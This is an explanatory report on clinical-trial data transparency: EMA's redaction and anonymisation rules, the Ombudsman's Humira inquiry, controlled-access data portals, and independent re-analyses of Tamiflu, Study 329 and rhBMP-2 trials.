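The figure of one page in 10,000 makes the system look slightly more open than it is. Clinical reports contain so many routine tables that hiding a single number in an important one would barely affect the percentage. Companies can also leave confidential information out of their study reports in the first place, and such omissions don't count as redactions. Stephen Bamford, a senior official at the drug company Janssen, advised companies to do this, according to Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical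 Data Publication Policy*. However, they can only follow his advice so far, because regulators prescribe much of what a report must contain.

### What the Ombudsman found behind the Humira redactions

Outside researchers cannot check whether EMA accepts too many redactions because they do not have the unredacted text. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, had it when she examined the three Humira reports. However, those redactions dated from EMA's 2014 settlement with AbbVie, before Policy 0070 and its justification tables existed. Her inquiry is therefore better evidence of how the agency behaved under legal pressure than of how the present procedure works.

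BioCentury's *EMA responds to EU Ombudsman on AbbVie redactions* (2015) reports that EMA's deputy director, Andreas Pott, blamed the "massive amount of documents reviewed and the time pressure" for the redactions that the agency admitted were wrong. In at least one case, staff seem to have judged the redaction correctly at first. In a question to EMA, the European Ombudsman cited an internal email suggesting that a sentence AbbVie wanted to hide reflected standard practice in clinical trials. Seventeen days later, another email called the redaction acceptable.

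At the end of the inquiry, the European Ombudsman still objected to four sets of redactions. The most serious was in a study of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. EMA had withheld parts of two tables that showed how well different groups of patients, including smokers and non-smokers, responded to Humira. It argued that AbbVie was using the figures to plan dose adjustments. The Ombudsman replied that the tables compared patients on the same dose. The published text about one table said there were no clinically important differences between the groups, but she thought the numbers supported a different conclusion for at least some of them. If she was right, the redaction was material, and readers of the public version had no way to tell.

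EMA had made a similar argument for redacting tables of tissue results, which it said would reveal a new dosing schedule. According to the European Ombudsman, those tables contained no data on different schedules either.

The other two disputes were about smaller details. EMA had withheld the drug's lot numbers because they could reveal where and when AbbVie made each batch. O'Reilly noted that every box of medicine carries a lot number, and that researchers might need the numbers to check whether an odd result came from one bad batch. EMA's guidance now lists lot numbers among items that are never confidential. EMA had also withheld two measurements from a passage on handling blood samples, releasing the rest because it was already public. O'Reilly objected that a law on access to documents would be pointless if it covered only what people could already read.

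EMA told the European Ombudsman that justifying redactions in detail would waste resources and delay publication. She accepted that EMA need not defend every redacted word, but insisted that it obtain enough evidence to judge a company's claim for itself, because otherwise the company would in effect decide what was confidential. She closed the inquiry in June 2016, broadly satisfied with EMA's progress and pleased that the new procedure made companies justify each redaction.

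She also suggested that companies submit a schedule of which redacted information they could release later and what event would trigger the release. In her view, only patients' personal data should stay redacted permanently. EMA has since taken some steps in that direction. It reassesses commercial redactions when a company submits an already published report with a later application, because it acknowledges that confidentiality can change over time. According to EMA, version 1.5 of the guidance also introduced temporary redactions for ongoing trials in which patients and doctors do not know who is getting which treatment. Publishing interim results from such a trial could reveal who is getting which.

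### Anonymisation protects patients

EMA handles personal data separately from commercial secrets, because a company can agree to publish its own secrets but cannot waive its patients' privacy. The company chooses how to anonymise its reports and remains responsible for the result. EMA comments on the method but does not formally approve it. EMA also publishes the company's account of the anonymisation, so readers learn much more about how a company protected its patients than about why it hid a commercial detail.

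Names and telephone numbers are easy to remove and of little use to researchers. Details such as age, sex, country and the date of a hospital visit are harder to handle, because they can identify somebody only in combination. Suppose someone knows that their neighbour, a 47-year-old woman from Portugal, took part in a trial. If the report describes four Portuguese women aged 47, a guess has a 1 in 4 chance of picking her. If the company gives only five-year age bands, and 12 Portuguese women fall into hers, the chance drops to 1 in 12.

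In general, if *k* people share the same visible traits, the chance of picking out one of them is 1/*k*. EMA advises companies to keep this below a limit of 0.09, though they can justify a different one. Since 1 ÷ 0.09 is 11.1, the limit means groups of about 11. (Strictly it means 12, because 1/11 is 0.0909.)

The EMA recommends applying the limit on re-identification risk to the most exposed patient. If a trial of 1,000 people includes a single 90-year-old, that person's risk is 1/1, even if everyone else is in a group of 100 similar patients. The company then has to make that person's age less precise or remove it. Trials in rare diseases have many patients who are easy to single out, so companies have to remove more detail from those reports.

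The formula doesn't cover every risk. If all 12 women in the neighbour's group had been treated for depression, a reader would learn that she had too, without knowing which record was hers. EMA therefore accepts an alternative test, which requires that nobody be able to single out a person, link records about them or infer something new about them.

EMA found that companies measured the risk numerically for only 4 of the 54 applications in the first year, using the 0.09 limit each time. For 34 others, they rated it in words such as "low" or "high".

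### An attempt to identify patients

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report anonymized under EMA* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the limit works in practice. The report came from a trial of nepafenac, an anti-inflammatory eye drop, in people with diabetes having cataract surgery. The company Privacy Analytics anonymised it by altering details until even the upper end of the estimated re-identification risk was no higher than 0.09. A separate firm, Good Research, then tried to identify the 500 participants from the United States, where public records make this easiest.

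The searchers looked through social media, voter registers, hospital records and reports of side effects. They filed freedom of information requests and tried to match the five deaths in the trial with public death records. They also considered recruiting the same patients again.

They found six possible matches, or 1.2% of the 500, and had low confidence in all of them. Each took an average of 24.2 hours of work. Nobody checked whether the matches were correct, because the drug company did not hold the patients' names. In the earlier studies that Branson and colleagues reviewed, about 23% of suspected matches were correct, which Branson and colleagues regard as an upper limit. At that rate, one or two of the six would be correct.

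The result is reassuring, but it covers only one report. The trial was fairly large and the condition common, which makes patients harder to identify than in a small trial of a rare disease. Some of the authors worked for Novartis, a division of which ran the trial, or for Privacy Analytics, which had anonymised the report. However, the searchers worked independently and did not tell either company who their suspected matches were. The search also took place before AI agents could do much of this work, so the 24 hours needed per match are probably less of a deterrent now.

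Other publications can also weaken a report's anonymisation. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* describes how a drug company checked draft journal articles against documents that were already public. In several cases, combining an article's details about patients with published regulatory documents made it easier to identify someone. A company that anonymises a report can't know what will later be published elsewhere.

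Mistakes in preparing the files are another risk. In 2017, a company supplied a file in which readers could see through the redactions. A member of the public noticed the next day, and EMA took the documents down within 48 hours of publishing them. It judged the risk to patients negligible.

### What anonymisation costs researchers

To protect patients, companies have removed some of the most useful parts of the reports. A study report usually includes narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients who had serious side effects. In the first year, 38 of the 54 applications had narratives to anonymise, and companies blacked them out completely in 27 of those. In 11 applications, they also removed mentions of side effects throughout the reports, according to EMA.

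Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, reviewed 13 academic projects that had used unpublished trial reports, all from before the policy. Every project needed the methods and summary results, which survive anonymisation fairly well. Those that examined side effects in detail also needed the patient narratives. In one project on duloxetine, a drug then under study for urinary incontinence, the summary tables recorded a patient's "nervous breakdown" as a mental disorder, and eight further events in five patients appeared only in the narratives. The 13 projects were not a representative sample, and most had reached different conclusions from the published articles. Still, the duloxetine example shows what a reader loses when a company redacts an entire narrative.

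Companies can often protect patients by altering details instead of removing them. For example, if they shift all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, the reader can still see that a seizure came two days after the first dose. Ferran and Nevitt stress that researchers need to follow this sequence of treatments and events. In the first year, however, companies mainly blacked out text in 41 applications and mainly altered it in only two.

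EMA has since become stricter. Under the 2025 rules, companies must publish the names of side effects by default, in both narratives and summary tables. They may redact an entire narrative only in exceptional cases, and must explain in their published anonymisation report why nothing less would protect the patient.

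## How do controlled-access portals for trial data work, and who uses them?

The European and Canadian regulators do not publish individual patients' records, but since 2013 drug companies have offered some of these records through controlled-access portals. Researchers sign a contract and usually work on a remote computer that blocks downloads. These restrictions provide some of the protection, so companies can leave in more detail about each patient than they could safely publish.

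The largest portal is Vivli, which opened in 2018 and describes itself in *Health Data Sharing Platforms* as a neutral go-between. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) belongs to a consortium of drug companies and research funders. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project mainly handles Johnson & Johnson's trials, and Project Data Sphere covers only cancer.

### One request, from proposal to paper

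A team based in Rennes, France, used YODA to check three trials of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression made by Johnson & Johnson's drug division, Janssen. The check was part of a larger project, which the team reported in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022). They randomly sampled 62 of the main trials behind medicines approved in the EU and asked the companies for the patient data. One team member would then redo each trial's main analysis without having seen the company's.

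The team first asked YODA for the esketamine data on 18 May 2020, but the data were not available. In March 2021, YODA told the team it could now request them.

In *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked for Johnson & Johnson, explain how YODA handles a request. The applicant completes a training module and submits a research proposal. Several YODA clinicians read the proposal without knowing who wrote it or who is funding the work. They check that the scientific purpose is clear, that the answer would add to general medical knowledge, and that the data could provide that answer. They don't examine the statistics in depth.

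The company also reviews the request, again without the applicant's name. It checks whether the data exist and are ready to share, and whether it has already done a similar analysis. In one case, a researcher wanted to know why patients had failed the screening for some cancer trials. The company replied that it had not always recorded the reasons, and the researcher went ahead anyway. YODA makes the final decision and posts both reviews online.

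Yale and the researcher's institution then sign a data-use agreement. The researcher promises not to try to identify patients, not to copy or share the data, and to use the data only for the approved project. The data can't be used for lawsuits or commercial projects. The agreement lasts a year and can be renewed. A researcher who finds a notable safety problem must tell the company, because manufacturers are legally required to report such findings to regulators.

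Researchers analyze the data on a remote server that holds both the patient records and the statistical software, and they cannot download the records. The Rennes team got its data in October 2021, 17 months after first asking, and waited another 28 days for some that was missing. In one trial, the team counted 303 randomly assigned patients, while the company had counted 297. The team had no clear list of who had been assigned to which treatment. The list arrived two months after the team asked for it, and showed that six of the 303 should not have been counted.

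Researchers are supposed to take only results out of the workspace. Some data services, such as national statistics offices, inspect every table before releasing it, because a row describing a single patient could identify them. YODA asks for a copy of each abstract or manuscript before publication, mainly to keep track of projects. It also requires a summary of the results from every project, published or not, and posts it online, so findings that no journal publishes are less likely to be lost. The Rennes team published its paper in May 2022, two years after its first request.

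### Who decides, and whether the company can refuse

YODA took its present form with Johnson & Johnson in 2014, and insisted on making the final decision about who gets the data. The other portals leave more power with the companies. The table's last row draws on *Discoverability of information on clinical trial data-sharing platforms*, which compared seven platforms in 2019, and on *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use*.

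| | CSDR | YODA | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company checks the request, then an independent panel reviews it | YODA | Depends on each company's rules |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, at the first check | No, but it can report that data are unavailable | Yes |
| What researchers get | Anonymised patient records | Anonymised patient records and supporting documents | Anonymised patient records |
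| Where they work | Usually a locked workspace | Usually a locked workspace | A locked workspace, or their own computer if the company allows it |
| Who pays | Member companies and funders | Johnson & Johnson | Membership fees and grants |

All three require a signed agreement. Project Data Sphere is much more open. The CEO Roundtable on Cancer, a nonprofit led by company executives, started it in 2014. Registered users who accept its terms can download most datasets without submitting a proposal for scientific review, so companies control access mainly by choosing what to upload. Many of the early datasets covered only the comparison group, so researchers can use them to study how a cancer progresses but not to check whether the new drug worked.

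Vivli publishes its refusals in *Reasons for Denial*, which lists the company, the proposal and the reason for each. Pfizer, for example, turned down a project on predicting how children and adolescents respond to antidepressants because it fell outside the company's data-sharing policy.

The Rennes team also had a request refused at Vivli, where it had asked for six studies from three companies. Pfizer had bought the rights to one of the studies, but Vivli told the team that Pfizer did not have the data and referred it to the original investigator, who no longer had rights to the data. After this was sorted out, Pfizer refused the request, saying the project lacked scientific merit. A journal had already peer-reviewed the team's plan and agreed to publish the study whatever it found, and YODA accepted the same plan. Pfizer may have had a defensible reason, but a company has a conflict of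 interest when it judges the merit of a project that would check its own trial.

At CSDR, the company checks a proposal before the panel reviews it. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, has managed the panel's review. Few proposals fail the company's check. CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements* shows that several of the proposals that failed did not ask for patient records.

Companies have much more influence over which trials researchers can request. Researchers can ask CSDR about trials that it does not list, and by September 2022 they had asked about 1,791. According to CSDR's *Metrics*, the companies refused 1,034 of these, or 58%. Companies differed widely, with GSK agreeing to 216 of 303 and the Japanese company Eisai agreeing to 6 of 67.

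*A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (2023) reports that researchers cannot request about half of the patient data behind newly registered medicines. Some companies refuse requests for a trial's data while they are still following its patients, or until both the European and American regulators have approved the drug.

The Rennes team obtained data for only 10 of its 62 trials, or 16%. Companies said that 13 of the other 52 had extension studies still running and that 9 were confidential. Most of the 52 belonged to companies that had a data-sharing policy. In a second project, the same researchers picked 62 trials that the portals already listed, and companies agreed to share 90% of them. A researcher therefore has a good chance of getting data from a listed trial, but the trials that regulators relied on for a recent approval are often not listed.

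### How much researchers use the portals

Vivli updates its figures every quarter, while the latest from CSDR date from spring 2024.

| | CSDR, April 2024 | Vivli, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies listed | 3,072 | 8,711 |
| Requests submitted | 757 | 2,233 |
| Approved | 484 | 1,054 |
| Refused | 117 | 281 |
| Papers published | 129 | 646 |

CSDR's refusals include proposals that the panel told researchers to revise and resubmit. YSPH-DSDE's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a guide from Yale's public health school, puts YODA at over 500 trials and 215 publications from 166 projects. The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020) summarises an earlier article by YODA's co-director and colleagues, written when YODA had granted only 117 requests, which had produced 26 manuscripts.

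Vivli had received about 621 requests by November 2022, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022), so the total has more than tripled in four years. CSDR lists fewer studies than the 3,722 it had in April 2019. Some of its companies, including Sanofi and Takeda, now share data through Vivli.

Researchers abandon far more requests than the portals refuse. At Vivli, they have withdrawn 865 requests, about three times the number denied. At CSDR, more than 200 applicants withdrew or stopped replying before they got access, nearly twice as many as the companies and the panel turned down. The operators don't say why. Some applicants presumably lost interest or funding, while others may have learned that the data could not answer their question or given up on the paperwork. So a low refusal rate is weak evidence that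 access is easy.

For proposals submitted in 2021, CSDR reports an average of 2 months for the company's checks, 1 month for the panel and 1.4 months for the contract. The total averaged 5.5 months, but only four of those proposals had led to data access when CSDR calculated it. The Rennes team waited longer, a median of 253 days for the ten trials whose data it obtained through portals or directly from companies.

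### Few projects check the original result

Researchers can use a portal to ask a new question, such as whether older patients respond differently to a drug, or to check whether the company analysed its own trial correctly. Neither CSDR nor Vivli separates these two uses in its headline figures. The best available evidence comes from Siebert and colleagues, who found 88 published outputs from CSDR, YODA and Vivli, of which only 3 were re-analyses of the original trial.

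That is about 3% of outputs, and the share of requests could be higher. Researchers who confirm a published result may struggle to get the confirmation into a journal, so some checks probably never appear. The count is also several years old, and the Rennes team has since added ten re-analyses. Still, the figure would have to be far too low for checking to be a common use of these portals.

The low share matters because most projects that ask a new question use the data without checking them. If a company wrongly classed some patients' relapses as ordinary bad days, fifty teams could use the dataset to study age, sex or dose, and all of them would probably carry the mistake into their own results. A portal can therefore receive thousands of requests and be very useful to medicine while nearly all of the companies' original claims remain unchecked.

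There are two reasonable replies. Careful researchers often begin by reproducing the published figures, so they may catch a gross error even when they are studying a different question. And a company that knows anyone could check its work has a reason to be careful, even if nobody checks. The second reply is weaker when the company can decline to list a trial or can judge the merit of the request.

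Few people have much to gain from checking trial results. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (2026) points out that academic careers still depend heavily on how many papers a researcher publishes, and that many shared datasets go unused. The people who ran the trials are also less willing to share data for checking than for other research. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of them would share data for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials, but only 73% would for a re-analysis.

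### Complaints from researchers

Researchers complain most about delay. CSDR attributes it largely to slow contract reviews at researchers' own institutions, unanswered questions, the timing of company meetings and enquiries about unlisted trials. It says accepting the standard contract greatly shortens the process. CSDR has a point, since the Rennes team admits that its own legal department was slow. But the team also waited months for companies to prepare data, a delay that researchers cannot control.

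The workspaces are awkward to use. YODA's users have reported that the platform was hard to navigate and that programs sometimes closed without warning, losing their work. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the platforms are expensive and limited to licensed software, but defend them as a reasonable way to stop data from spreading. Researchers can apply to work outside the platform if they explain why they need to and how they will protect the data, though YODA rejects some of these applications.

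Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney (2022), who specialise in meta-analyses of patient records, are more concerned about what is missing from the data. In *Sharing individual participant data*, they report that some datasets are heavily redacted or cover only the patients and outcomes in the published article. If the company has removed all dates, researchers can't thoroughly check whether it assigned patients to treatments at random. They may also be unable to question the people who ran the trial. Rydzewska and colleagues suggest that the clinical study report may sometimes reveal more than data available only through remote access.

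Anonymisation causes some of these gaps, both on portals and elsewhere. Novo Nordisk gave the Rennes team remote access to two trials of semaglutide, a diabetes drug now also sold for weight loss. The company had deleted the patients' body weight to protect their identities, although weight was a key outcome.

Trials by universities are scarce too. Rydzewska and colleagues note that only 10 of the 3,374 studies CSDR once listed came from academic funders. The operators' main defence is that preparing old trials takes work. When a researcher asked YODA for all 123 trials on its list, YODA estimated that preparing them would take more than six months, and the researcher settled for those that were ready.

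The most serious problem for meta-analysis is that researchers often cannot combine data from different portals. Ideally, they would put every patient's data from every relevant trial into one dataset. They cannot do this if the trials are split between two portals whose locked workspaces don't let data out. Even if one portal allows downloads, its contract will probably forbid uploading the data to another. Researchers then have to summarise each trial separately and combine the summaries, which rules out many of the more detailed analyses.

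Portals that cover many companies reduce the problem. At CSDR, 135 of the 735 proposals submitted since 2014 involved more than one sponsor. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials* (2026), which compares survival and side effects in men and women with cancer, used data from nine companies through Vivli. It also used data from YODA under request 2022-4889. The number seems to include the year of the request, which would mean the paper took about four years.

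There is no well-known case of a leak from any of the four portals, or of a researcher using one to identify a patient. The evidence is limited, because neither Vivli nor CSDR includes security incidents in its public figures and a researcher who broke the rules would have good reason to hide it. The locked workspaces may have prevented leaks, or few people may have wanted to misuse the data. Ross and colleagues write that people continue to voice concerns about misuse and misinterpretation.

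### The European Medicines Agency's pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration collects patient records itself instead of leaving them with the companies, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has mostly worked from the companies' own analyses. EMA receives some patient records as long PDF listings, which are hard to analyse. Since 2022, it has run a pilot in which companies voluntarily submit the records as structured electronic files, so that European regulators can analyse them while assessing the drug.

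The pilot is small, having covered thirteen applications by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). The interim report, EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some benefit for assessing drugs, such as having fewer questions to put to the company. They thought the detailed analyses were most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. EMA recorded no data-protection incidents. Because the survey measured participants' opinions, it is better evidence that the process is workable than that it leads to better decisions.

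Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, scheduled a final report for the end of 2025, but in August 2026 EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* still listed only the interim report. The pilot remains open to new participants while EMA prepares for new EU pharmaceutical legislation, which is expected to require electronic patient data with every new marketing application, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2025). The legislation was still provisional in May 2026, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package*, and Psarelli expected it to take effect in 2028 or later.

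EMA has no plans to build a portal for these files. In a paper for companies in the pilot, EMA (2024) explains that it will handle public requests for the files under Policy 0043, as it does for its other documents. It will refuse requests while it is assessing the drug. After that, the company will have five working days to justify any redactions, and EMA will release the data only once they are anonymised, as it already does with the PDF listings. The second phase of Policy 0070, which would make publication of patient data automatic, was postponed and is still not in force.

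This would remove some of the obstacles that the Rennes team met. A company could not refuse a request on the grounds that the project lacked merit, and researchers could analyse the data on any computer and combine them with other data. However, EMA would have no contract to stop recipients from passing the records on or trying to identify patients. Anonymisation would be the only protection, so the released files would probably contain less detail than the same trial's data in a locked workspace.

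## What did re-analysis of released trial evidence find?

Outsiders who have re-analysed drug trials from the companies' own records have found published accounts that left out trials or side effects, or emphasised outcomes that were not in the protocol. They have rarely found errors in the companies' calculations.

Re-analysis can mean either recalculation or reinterpretation. In a recalculation, researchers repeat the original method on the original data to see whether they get the same numbers. In a reinterpretation, they question the method, such as which patients the company counted or how it labelled side effects. For the invented AI company, researchers could recalculate the result to check that the typical tester got answers to 4 out of 150 requests, or reinterpret it by questioning whether those were the right 150 requests.

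### Tamiflu and hospital admissions

In the 2000s governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu, partly because they believed it kept patients out of hospital. That belief relied heavily on an article by Kaiser and colleagues (2003), which pooled ten Roche trials and reported 59% fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. Journals had published only two of the ten trials in full. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this article without seeing the other eight trials.

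Tom Jefferson and other Cochrane researchers spent four years trying to get the full clinical study reports, and BMJ editors helped them pressure Roche. They received the reports in late 2013, according to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*.

Jefferson and colleagues based their 2014 review on the clinical study reports of 20 Tamiflu trials and regulators' comments, rather than on journal articles. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The team found no reduction in hospital admissions. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra vomited. Fewer Tamiflu patients had pneumonia recorded, but most trials had no strict definition of it, and the benefit was no longer clear in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form.

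Roche rejected the review's conclusions and stood by its data. In 2015, with a grant from Roche, Dobson and colleagues published in the *Lancet* their own analysis of individual participant data from nine trials. They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 17.8 hours across all patients, almost the same as Cochrane's figure, but by 25.2 hours among patients with confirmed influenza. Among the confirmed cases, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu were hospitalized, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo.

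The two sides therefore largely agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which patients to count. An antiviral drug can't be expected to help someone with a different illness, which favours counting only confirmed cases. But the trials confirmed many infections by a rise in antibodies, and the Cochrane team argued that Tamiflu might itself reduce antibody production. If so, some infected patients on the drug would not be counted, and the drug and placebo groups would no longer be comparable.

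*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* finds general agreement that oseltamivir (Tamiflu) shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy adults. The paper adds that no trials can be pooled to measure the drug's effect on severe outcomes, but observational studies consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending the drug, according to a timeline by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford. The full trial reports thus settled how much Tamiflu shortens symptoms, but whether it reduces hospital admissions remained in dispute.

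### Study 329 and teenage depression

Study 329 tested the antidepressants paroxetine and imipramine against placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran it in the 1990s. The 2001 journal article, by Keller and colleagues, presented paroxetine as effective and generally safe for this age group.

In 2013 a group of researchers called on companies to correct misreported trials and said outsiders would do it if the companies didn't. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, so Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues re-analysed it in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). The clinical study report was already on GSK's website. GSK approved the team's analysis plan in just over five weeks and gave the team the individual participant data through a portal.

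The team followed the trial's original protocol. The main outcome was the change on a depression scale from 0 to 52, and under the protocol a difference of 4 points counted as large enough to matter to patients. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, so the drop on paroxetine was 1.6 points larger than on placebo. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large between the three groups about one time in five (P = 0.20).

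Le Noury and colleagues report no discrepancies between their efficacy calculations and those in the company's clinical study report, but they disagreed with the company about which results counted. The protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and none of them showed a significant benefit. The only significant results came from four outcomes that the protocol did not mention. The company's report said these outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before the trial researchers learned who had taken which drug. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it.

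The protocol also required an overall test of all three groups and allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if that test was significant. The company had reported the pairwise comparisons anyway. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians disagree about this rule, and they printed the pairwise comparisons in an appendix.

The re-analysis changed the picture of harms much more. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injuring behaviour according to each account.

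| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-analysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had mostly recorded these events as "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. The re-analysis team coded the doctors' original wording with a standard medical dictionary, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. It also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs. Both choices are defensible, but other analysts could have chosen differently, and the team notes that deciding three of the cases differently would change the totals. One imipramine case and one placebo case were classed only as "possible".

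To check whether the report had captured every side effect, the team needed the case report forms, which doctors fill in for each patient during a trial. After long negotiations, GSK put all 275 forms, about 77,000 pages, on the portal. The team called the portal the "periscope" because it showed one page at a time on a single remote screen. Nobody could print, annotate or sort the forms, and in practice only one person could do the work. Examining a third of the forms took about a thousand hours.

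The team checked the forms of 93 patients, mainly those who had left the trial early. The forms for the 31 patients on paroxetine recorded 159 side effects, while the company's listings had 136. At least 1,000 pages were missing, with no visible pattern. The team did not check the other 182 patients' forms, so the total number of unlisted side effects is unknown.

GSK did not accept that the 2001 article was misleading, writing that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". David Healy and Jon Jureidini, two members of the re-analysis team, had worked for people suing the company, Healy as an expert witness in paroxetine cases and Jureidini as a paid expert in a class action over Study 329. The team tried to limit the effect of any bias by coding blind and posting its data for others to re-analyse.

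Britain's drug regulator advised against paroxetine for under-18s in 2003, after seeing more of GSK's data. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud the following year. The re-analysis came only after both actions, but the case has affected how researchers treat old trials. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much old trials with serious data problems affect the overall estimates.

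### One dataset, two reviews

Surgeons use a bone-growth protein called rhBMP-2 to fuse vertebrae, instead of taking bone from the patient's hip. Medtronic, which sells it, had paid for most of the good trials. In 2011 critics pointed out that the early company-funded articles had attributed no side effects to the product, and some doctors suspected it might cause cancer.

That August, Medtronic agreed to give its evidence to the YODA Project at Yale, which was not yet a portal for outside requests. YODA gave the same package to two teams, one at the University of York in Britain and one at Oregon Health & Science University. The package contained individual data on 2,091 participants in 17 trials, as well as protocols and internal reports. The teams had the same aims and schedule and did not communicate with each other. A Medtronic representative was among the reviewers of the drafts.

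Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) later set the results side by side in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews*. In the table, a ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common with and without the protein. The 95% confidence interval, in brackets, is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant.

| | York | Oregon |
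|---|---|---|
| Handling of surgical methods | Combined | Separate |
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | From the front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24). From the back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York found that the protein improved fusion, and Oregon found no significant improvement. Oregon's estimate for surgery from the back, 1.16, was slightly higher than York's overall figure. It was not statistically significant because it came from 637 patients rather than York's 1,078, which made the interval wider. York tested for differences in results between the surgical methods and found no sign of any, which supports combining them. Oregon accepted lower statistical power by analyzing them separately, because the operations differ in practice and carry different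 risks.

The cancer figures also depend on the choice of follow-up time. Oregon's ratio was alarming at 24 months but had fallen by 48 months, when the two teams' estimates nearly matched. Few patients in either group developed cancer, and the cases were of many different types, so Oregon's reviewers advised caution.

Both teams judged the protein much less favourably than the early articles had. The York team thought the reduction in pain was too small to matter clinically and wanted surgeons to explain the trade-off to patients. The Oregon team found it "difficult to identify clear indications" for using the product and concluded that the early articles had misrepresented its benefits and harms. Medtronic maintained that the product was safe and effective for its approved uses.

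Low and colleagues, who included members of both review teams and of YODA, could not agree on how much the differences mattered. They conclude that the exercise supports wider data sharing, which also favours YODA's own work. Still, the exercise shows that two competent teams can disagree about statistical significance even when neither has made a mistake. Someone who read only one of the reviews could not have known about the disagreement.

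### How often does checking change the answer?

These three cases attracted attention because people already doubted the published claims, so they can't show how often trials in general have such problems. Surveys of re-analyses have found very different rates.

In *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), Ebrahim and colleagues looked for every published article that had re-analysed a trial's individual data to answer the original question. They screened nearly 3,000 articles and read 226 in full, according to Stanford Medicine's *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions* (2014). They found 37 re-analyses. The Incidental Economist's *Reproducible science and randomized clinical trials* reports that the new interpretation differed from the original in 13 of them (35%).

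Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, started with 37 trials in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which require authors to share their data. They obtained usable data for 17. They reproduced the main results of 14 exactly and found errors in two others that did not affect the conclusions. The last article did not describe its methods well enough for them to check the results.

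Siebert and colleagues, the Rennes team, confirmed the main conclusions of all ten trials for which they got data. For five of them, the numbers matched only after extra verification, such as help from the company. They found no company that had changed its primary outcome.

| Survey | How the trials were chosen | Trials or re-analyses checked | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Somebody had published a re-analysis | 37 | 13 |
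| Naudet and colleagues | All eligible trials in two journals | 17 of 37 | 0, with 1 uncheckable |
| Siebert and colleagues | Random sample of trials behind EU approvals | 10 of 62 | 0 |

Selection explains part of the gap. Researchers are more likely to re-analyse a trial when they expect a different answer, and journals are more likely to publish a re-analysis that finds one. Ebrahim's 35% therefore comes from a small and unusual group of trials.

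Most of the 13 changed interpretations were also unlike the one in Study 329. Nine concluded that more patients should receive the treatment, and only one concluded that fewer should. Entirely independent teams carried out just 5 of the 37 re-analyses, and most of the others were by researchers re-analysing trials that they or their colleagues had run. The sample is therefore poor evidence about how often outsiders would overturn a company's claim.

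Disagreement over method accounts for more of the difference. In Ebrahim's sample, 18 re-analyses used a different statistical approach and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. HCPLive describes one example concerning methotrexate for scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. The original 2001 article found the drug ineffective because its benefit was not statistically significant. The later team used the same data to estimate the probability of a benefit and judged that the drug probably helped.

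Naudet and colleagues deliberately avoided such disagreements by repeating each analysis exactly as the article described it, and only for the primary outcomes. They mostly received data that the original researchers had already cleaned and prepared, so they would not have noticed an earlier mistake, such as a side effect that nobody copied from a patient's form. Study 329 would probably have passed their test, since the company's efficacy figures were correct.

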